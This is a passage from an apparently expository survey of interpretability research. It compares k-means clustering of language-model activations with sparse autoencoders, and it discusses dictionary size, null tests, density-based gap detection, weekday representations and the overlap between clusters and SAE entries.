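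For real models, where the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average overlap between entries, which should be high when entries mix the same features. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply when fewer than about 200 entries were active, and SAEs with about 200 active entries also did best at predicting labels from a few entries. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active entries. However, the earlier first-letter study found the cleanest entries with 25 to 100 active, so the best number may depend on which features one wants. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the overlap mainly to rule out numbers of active entries that are clearly too low.

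A clustering has only one active entry per activation, far below any of these numbers, so if activations are sums of features, its centroids inevitably mix features. This mixing is a flaw if an entry is meant to represent one feature, but desirable if it represents a group of similar activations.

### Deliberately small dictionaries

A small dictionary is useful when a question needs only a few clusters. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) wanted a short list of the steps that reasoning models take, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning and averaged the activations within each sentence to reduce the influence of individual words. They trained TopK SAEs on these averages with only 5 to 50 entries, three active per sentence. When they needed a single category for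 a sentence, they used the most active entry.

They tried ten sizes and six layers for each of nine models, and scored each result with language models acting as judges. The score was the average of three measures:

- Consistency is how accurately a judge can tell whether a sentence belongs to a category, given only the category's title and description.
- Completeness is how well sentences fit the categories assigned to them.
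- Independence is the share of pairs of categories that the judge considers sufficiently different in function.

The combined score rose with dictionary size, but most of the gain came before the dictionary reached 10 to 20 categories. Venhoff and colleagues chose between 5 and 15 for each model. For one model, a person labelled the 15 categories without seeing the automatic labels. The two sets of labels matched for 8 categories and partly matched for 6, which suggests that most of the categories are recognisable.

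Small dictionaries also seem to be more reproducible. When Venhoff and colleagues trained the 15-entry SAE from five random starts, an average of 93% of entries matched between runs (cosine above 0.7). But they also report that the entries within a dictionary generally had cosines close to 1 with each other. If that was true of this SAE, even entries for different categories could count as matches, and the match rate would be weak evidence that the categories were stable. Comparing the sentences assigned to each category across runs would be a better test.

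The small dictionary suits this task because averaging and the choice of text had already removed much of the variation. Fifteen clusters of individual tokens from ordinary web text would probably separate little more than punctuation, common words and a few broad topics.

### Choosing K

People often choose $K$ by plotting error against it and looking for an elbow, the point where the curve flattens. This aims for the most accuracy per entry, but it works only if the data have a characteristic scale. If the error follows $K^{-2/d}$, the curve from 1 to 100 has the same shape as the curve from 100 to 10,000, apart from its height. Someone who sees an elbow at 20 on the first plot will see one at 2,000 on the second. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, with no elbow. The k-means errors for Gemma's layer 6 are close to such a line.

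Exemplar Partitioning fixes how far a member can be from its exemplar instead of fixing $K$, but the number of regions is very sensitive to the distance setting $p$. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each halving of $p$ roughly quadruples the number of regions, from 325 at $p = 8$ to 1,193 at $p = 4$, 5,129 at $p = 2$ and 20,295 at $p = 1$.

Description length has a stronger theoretical basis. It counts the bits needed to name an activation's cluster, describe its position within the cluster and store the dictionary. Doubling $K$ adds one bit to the name. If a cluster's members are spread evenly along $d$ directions, doubling $K$ also shrinks the cluster by a factor of $2^{1/d}$ in each direction, which saves $1/d$ bits per direction, or one bit in total. These two changes cancel, but the larger dictionary takes more bits to store. Adding clusters therefore shortens the description only where activations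 are unevenly spread, which is a sensible condition for calling something a cluster. The best dictionary size still depends on how precisely one wants to describe each activation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that an existing version for SAEs can compare only dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error.

The best dictionary size for a labelled task depends on the task. In Rumbelow's tests, predicting text labels from all regions worked best with the largest dictionary, while detecting a concept from one region on AxBench worked best with a middle-sized one. Judges' scores, such as those for the reasoning categories, are higher at sizes where the clusters are easy to describe and tell apart. Smaller dictionaries tend to be more reproducible, at least among SAEs. Compute also limits dictionary size, because larger dictionaries need larger batches or longer training to update every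 entry.

Hierarchical clustering lets one choose the number of clusters after fitting. Ward's method, which Dalvi and colleagues used on BERT, produces a tree that one can cut into any number of clusters, and each smaller cluster lies inside a larger one. Clusters from separate k-means runs don't nest this way, so a cluster from the run with 8,000 entries may contain activations from several clusters in the run with 1,000. The tree needs far more memory than k-means, but one can build it over a few thousand centroids or exemplars instead of over the activations. A reader could then start with a cluster of colour words and look inside it for *rouge* and *bleu*.

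## Testing whether the clusters are interpretable and real

K-means divides any set of activations into clusters, so finding clusters is little evidence that they are interpretable or real. It also matters whether a person can name what a cluster's members share, whether the cluster affects the language model's behaviour, and whether few activations lie between it and its neighbours, since a cluster may be only a section of a continuum. A cluster can meet some of these criteria and not others. For example, if a dictionary split the circle of hues into ten equal arcs, people could name the clusters and the model might well use the colours, but there would be no gaps between the arcs.

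### Recognising a cluster from its members

One informal experiment applied k-means recursively to activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to test whether the clusters are recognisable. The experimenter collected nearly 25 million activations from layer 20, centred them, rescaled them to length one, and fitted 64 clusters to a random million of them. The experimenter then ran k-means within each cluster to split it in two, and repeated this until there were 2,048 clusters, so every small cluster lies inside a larger one.

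Some splits made sense. A cluster of nouns divided into physical things and social or abstract ones, and the physical things then divided into objects and spaces. Other splits didn't, such as a split of the verbs that left *is*, *was* and *are* on both sides. Several of the smallest clusters contained the word *in*, but in different settings: after a verb, in medical text, or at the start of a sentence.

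To measure this, the experimenter showed a language model judge two sets of 20 snippets, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The judge had to pick the single-cluster set, so guessing would be right half the time. Across 500 trials per dictionary, the judge was right about 97% of the time for clusters and about 79% for entries from a 65,536-entry SAE. It was almost as accurate on the 64 large clusters as on the 2,048 small ones.

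The experimenter points out a confound. The snippets were the 20 best matches for each cluster or SAE entry, but they were chosen from very different numbers of candidates. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so its snippets were the top 0.01%. Each SAE entry had about 39, so its snippets were the top half and included many weak activations, which are often hard to interpret.

The figure of 39 may be too low because it comes from dividing 2.55 million activations by the number of entries, and a token usually activates many SAE entries at once. With 50 active per token, the average entry would have about 1,950 candidates, and the snippets would be the top 1%. This selection would still be about 80 times less selective than the one for the clusters. But the 2,048 small clusters had only about 5,000 candidates each, and they scored slightly higher than the 64 large ones, so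 selectivity may explain only part of the gap.

A fair test would use the same text for both methods, compare entries with similar numbers of candidates, and draw snippets either from the same percentiles of each entry's matches or at random from all its members. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) do something similar in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where they test an SAE entry's description using 50 texts that activate the entry at varying strengths and 50 that don't.

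The choice of decoys also matters, because a judge can pass the Qwen test by noticing that the marked word is always *in*. Occurrences of *in* from the neighbouring clusters would be harder decoys. A judge who could still pick out the medical occurrences would have recognised more than the word itself.

### The interpretability fraction

Shafran and colleagues compared their mixtures of factor analyzers with public SAEs on a different measure. They took 50 activations for each method and broke each one into parts $v_i$. For the mixture, with 8,000 clusters, the parts are a centroid and an offset within the cluster. For an SAE, each active entry multiplied by its coefficient is a part. The interpretability fraction is the share of the parts' total length that belongs to interpretable parts:

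$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert_2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert_2},$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of parts labelled interpretable. The average was 0.96 for the mixtures and 0.29 for the SAEs.

However, each kind of part had its own criterion:

- A centroid counted as interpretable if a description based on the cluster's typical texts fitted the activation's context.
- For an offset, graduate students compared the activation's nearest neighbours within the cluster with the members furthest from it. The offset passed if the neighbours shared a concept that the distant members lacked or showed much more weakly.
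- An SAE entry passed if its ready-made description on Neuronpedia, a public website, related to the activation's context. A language model made this judgement, and its labels agreed substantially with 100 human ones (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

An SAE entry can fail because its description is poor, even if its activations have something in common. The offset can't fail this way because it needs no description. An SAE entry's description also comes from the texts that activate it most strongly, so it may not fit texts that activate it weakly.

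The formula also raises the mixture's score. If the centroid has length 10 and the offset length 4, an interpretable centroid guarantees a score of at least 0.71. Part of the centroid's length comes from the component that all activations share, which carries no information about this activation. An SAE can store that component in its constant offset, which isn't an entry and isn't counted. The difference between 0.96 and 0.29 is large enough that some of it probably reflects a real advantage in having two parts instead of dozens. Measuring that advantage would require subtracting the mean from the centroids and applying the neighbour comparison to SAE entries as well.

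### Putting a centroid into the model

The Qwen experimenter also tested whether clusters affect the model's behaviour. For the last token of a prompt, the experimenter changed the activation's direction from the dataset mean to that of a cluster's centroid, kept its distance from the mean the same, and let the model continue the text.

In one example, the prompt ended partway through a Java import statement, after *import java*. The model normally continued with a package from Java's standard library. With the centroid of a cluster for the token *org* in import statements, it continued with a package whose name begins with *org*. In the other example, the prompt ended mid-sentence after *was*. With the centroid of a cluster of sentence-ending full stops, the model produced a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

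These two cases are hand-picked, with no success rate over a random sample of clusters. They suggest that a centroid can substitute for a real activation. But the last token's activation strongly influences the next token, and the activation of almost any full stop would probably have had the same effect. So the examples don't show that the model treats the members of a cluster as one group.

A better test would insert the centroid of each *in* cluster into the same prompt and check whether the medical one leads to medical text. It would also need controls, such as a real member of the cluster and a random vector at the same distance from the mean. Shafran and colleagues test localisation and steering on many more centroids, but they mostly compare them with other methods rather than with such controls.

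### Null tests: random vectors

A null test repeats an analysis on data that lack the structure being tested for. If the score barely drops, the original score was poor evidence for that structure.

For clusters, the natural null is a set of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Comparing against it would have made Heimersheim's check on k-means informative. If the vectors are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, their density has a single peak, so k-means can only divide a continuum into parts.

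A one-dimensional example shows why the null is needed. Running k-means with two clusters on numbers from a standard normal distribution puts the entries at about −0.8 and 0.8, which explains $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance. Shuffling the numbers between the clusters would reduce this to almost zero. Someone who compared the two results might conclude that the data had two groups, although the density is highest at the boundary between the clusters.

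*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) found this problem in earlier claims about language models, including Abrahao's own. For each vocabulary item, the analysis averages the activations near the end of the network that precede it, then clusters these averages with k-means. The separation between clusters had looked hundreds of times stronger than chance when compared with shuffled clusters, but Gaussian vectors with matched covariance came within a factor of 1.1 to 1.75 of it.

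The remaining excess is a lower bound, as Abrahao notes, because the null includes directions of variance that the clusters create. Suppose the data are two tight groups, at −1 and 1. Their variance is 1, so the matched Gaussian is the standard normal distribution again. K-means explains 100% of the variance in the real data and 64% in the null, a ratio of only about 1.6 even though the clusters are perfect. Comparing the unexplained variance, 0% in the real data and 36% in the null, shows the difference more clearly.

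Abrahao also measured how much of the variance such groups account for. In 13 of 14 models, differences between ten clusters accounted for only 4–12% of the total, and differences between vocabulary items within a cluster for another 4–13%. The remaining 79–91% was variation among activations that precede the same item. The exception was GPT-2 XL, where the ten clusters accounted for 28%. A few broad categories can therefore be real and still leave most of the variance unexplained. These figures are compatible with the 72–87% that k-means explained on Pythia-70M, because Heimersheim fitted thousands of clusters directly to activations from other layers. Abrahao found about ten times less category structure in untrained models, so these categories are mostly a product of training.

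### Null tests: random networks and random dictionaries

Another null keeps the text and the architecture but removes everything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each SAE entry, then used the description to judge which tokens activated it. At 6.9 billion parameters, the largest size, these judgments scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. The trained network's advantage was clearer at the smallest sizes. Scores fell to near chance only when each occurrence of a token got a new random input vector.

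That last control suggests why random networks do so well. All occurrences of a word start from the same vector, and random layers leave them fairly similar. Heap and colleagues found that entries for random networks tended to respond to one or very few tokens in both early and late layers. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens.

K-means on a random network would therefore probably also pass the decoy test, with one cluster for *in* and another for *was*. The Qwen experiment did not include a random network as a control. Even the cluster for *in* in medical text might appear in a random network, because random attention layers still mix information from the surrounding words into each activation. Tony Plate warned about Elman's averages for the same reason.

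One can also randomise the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in which some of the weights stayed random. In the mildest version, each entry had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored close to normal ones on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for normal SAEs), predicting a label from one entry (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts about cities (0.73 against 0.72).

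However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning. A unit vector at that angle still has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can point in any perpendicular direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for normal SAEs. The results are a stronger criticism of the tests than of the SAEs, and the researchers present them that way.

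A similar null for clusters would take little compute. One would choose $K$ activations at random, assign every other activation to the nearest of them, and run the same interpretability tests as for k-means. If the random entries did equally well, the clusters' interpretability would come from the layout of the activations, with little contribution from the training objective. Exemplar Partitioning is close to this null because it never optimises its entries, and it did well on AxBench.

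### Looking for gaps

K-means divides points into clusters whether or not there are gaps between them, so finding gaps requires a method that measures density. HDBSCAN, for instance, keeps groups denser than their surroundings and labels the remaining points as noise. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies both methods to activations averaged over each sentence of reasoning from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. K-means assigned all 25,000 sentences to 12 clusters. HDBSCAN produced better-separated clusters but labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise.

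So HDBSCAN found no dense group for most of these sentences. This doesn't prove that the activations form a continuum, because density is hard to estimate from 25,000 points in the 100 dimensions kept after PCA, and the share of points labeled as noise depends on HDBSCAN's settings. Averaging activations over a sentence also blends tokens that might have formed separate groups.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models*, used a method with an explicit statistical test for gaps. It works in four steps:

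1. Estimate how many dimensions the activations fill locally.
2. Estimate the density around each activation from the distance to its 16th nearest neighbour.
3. Find the peaks of the density, and the saddle between each pair of neighbouring peaks, which is the densest point on the border between them.
4. Merge two peaks unless both are significantly denser than the saddle.

With 16 neighbours, each density estimate has an error of about 25%, so by a rough calculation a peak has to be about twice as dense as the saddle to survive.

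The data were 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the activations came from the last token of each prompt. In the first half of Llama-3-8B, the method found 60 to 70 peaks when the prompt included worked examples and fewer than 40 when it didn't. About 60% of the activations lay in areas dense enough for a reliable assignment when the prompt included examples, compared with only about 20% when it didn't. In the second half of the network, 10 to 20 peaks remained.

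With five examples per prompt, the peaks matched the subjects closely. At layer 4, more than 80% of the members came from one subject in 75 of 77 clusters. But the examples came from a set with only five per subject, so prompts on the same subject probably shared most of their text. The gaps between groups are real drops in density, but they may come from this repetition. The results without examples are a better guide to ordinary text, and in those results most activations lay in areas where the groups merge.

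For individual tokens, the clearest gaps are between different words. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) takes $m$ occurrences of each of many words and measures what share of a token's $m - 1$ nearest neighbours are the same word. In early and middle layers the share is close to 1, the value it would have if every other occurrence of the word were closer than any occurrence of a different word. In the last layers it falls to about 0.2–0.4 for the most varied text, still far above chance. This is evidence for single-word clusters in early and middle layers, but not for gaps between groups of words, such as nouns and verbs, or between different uses of one word.

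Conductance measures separation without estimating density. Each point is linked to its nearest neighbours, and a cluster's conductance is the share of its links that lead outside it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used low conductance to find 510 clusters in Pythia-14M, a very small model. It clustered vectors that record how each part of the network would respond if a particular token became more common in a particular context, rather than activations. The clusters included exponents in mathematics, sentence openings such as *Finally*, and abbreviations with full stops, and they remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

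Low conductance doesn't prove that there is a gap. If 1,000 points lie evenly around a circle and each links to its ten nearest neighbours, an arc of 100 points has 1,000 link ends, and 30 of its links lead outside. Its conductance is therefore 3%, although no gap separates it from the rest of the circle. A conductance score should be compared with a null, just as explained variance should.

### Seven weekdays or a ring

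*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about a single concept, the days of the week. Activations for the days lie in order around a circle, which some researchers had treated as continuous. Gupta and colleagues fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, and tested whether points on the ring between the days mean anything.

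They first moved an activation around the ring at constant speed in layer 2 of the Llama model. The model's output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly in between. Small changes to the activation also had the least effect near the days. Earlier work had found similar stability around activations that a model normally produces, so this suggests that the model rarely produces the points in between.

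They then looked for inputs that might fill the gaps:

- Adding a time of day to the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction off the ring that tracks late and early times shifted the prediction by one to two hours.
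- Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activation towards the centre of the ring. It stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days.
- In natural web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical distance from their average of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Neighbouring days are about 0.9 apart, so the groups overlap.

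To find out what caused the scatter in natural text, Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. This removed what the context added equally to all seven. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters.

If the scatter were equal in all directions in the plane of the ring, about a third of the raw activations would lie closer to a neighbouring day's average than to their own. After the subtraction, fewer than 1% would. So the weekday part of the activation is close to discrete, but the context adds a second part that blurs the groups, and k-means on the raw activations would be applied only to the blurred groups. An activation can therefore be a sum of parts, as the direction reading holds, with one part that takes only a few separate values.

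The evidence is limited partly because weekdays are especially likely to form separate clusters, since they have seven discrete values with one token each. Part of the step pattern came from the model's output scores for weekday names, although a weaker pattern remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those scores. They also caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations that a model normally produces.

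### Concepts that vary continuously

Bhalla and colleagues provide the best evidence for continua. Besides colours, they found smooth curves or surfaces for temperatures, ages and years in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an activation gradually from one average to another, the probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. SAE entries were active over overlapping parts of these curves. On the curve for years, some entries were instead active for years with the same last digit.

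The weekday results weaken the evidence from steering. When Gupta and colleagues moved activations along the same ring at different layers, they saw steps at layer 2 but a smooth change at layer 28, close to the output. Layer 19 is well past the middle of the network, so a smooth response there doesn't rule out discrete states in earlier layers. Repeating the test on colours or temperatures in an early layer would be more informative, but Gupta and colleagues leave colours to future work.

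The choice of prompts also affects whether gaps appear. Bhalla and colleagues used prompts that varied a concept in many small steps, such as hundreds of closely spaced hex codes, whose activations will tend to fill a surface. Ordinary text names a few colours very often and most others hardly ever, so its activations could look like a handful of clusters on the same surface. These gaps may therefore reflect what people write about rather than a limit on what the model can represent. Testing for such a limit requires prompts with intermediate values, such as the times of day in the weekday study.

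### Overlap between clusters and SAE entries

Groups of activations that both clustering and an SAE find are less likely to be products of either method's assumptions. Rumbelow measured how well Exemplar Partitioning's regions match SAE entries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 entries. For each region, Rumbelow listed the 100 tokens whose activations had the highest cosine with the region's mean or exemplar. For each SAE entry, the list held the tokens that activated it most, up to 100. The overlap score is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total length of the two lists, so two lists of 100 with 50 tokens in common score 0.5. A score above 0.5 counts as a strong match. The table gives the results for region means.

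| $p$ | Regions | Average score of best match | Regions with a strong match | SAE entries with a strong match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,295 | 0.295 | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 5,129 | 0.300 | 11.5% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 1,193 | 0.311 | 13.4% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 325 | 0.316 | 13.2% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 203 | 0.335 | 19.7% | 0.28% |

At most about one region in five had a strong match, and with exemplars only 7% to 18% did. The average scores are still far above chance, since two random lists of 100 tokens, drawn from several hundred thousand, would almost never have even one in common. The last column is low partly because a small dictionary can't match many SAE entries. Even if each of 203 regions matched a different entry, they would cover only about 1.5% of the entries in the comparison.

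The scores compare directions rather than clusters, because a token can be on a region's list without belonging to the region. The lists also include only the strongest matches, so a region and an SAE entry with nearly the same members would score poorly if they ranked those members differently. Rumbelow therefore warns that a low score doesn't show that either method misses concepts the other finds. A test of the clusters themselves would compare all the tokens in a region with all the tokens that activate an SAE entry.

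One would also expect limited overlap if activations are sums of parts. An SAE's entries for French and for red would each be active on many tokens outside a cluster for *rouge*, so neither would match it well.

Gordon and colleagues report a higher percentage, with 50% of their 510 clusters matching an SAE entry. They clustered a different kind of vector in Pythia-14M and took the SAE entries from Pythia-70M, so we can't tell from the two percentages which kind of cluster is closer to SAE entries.
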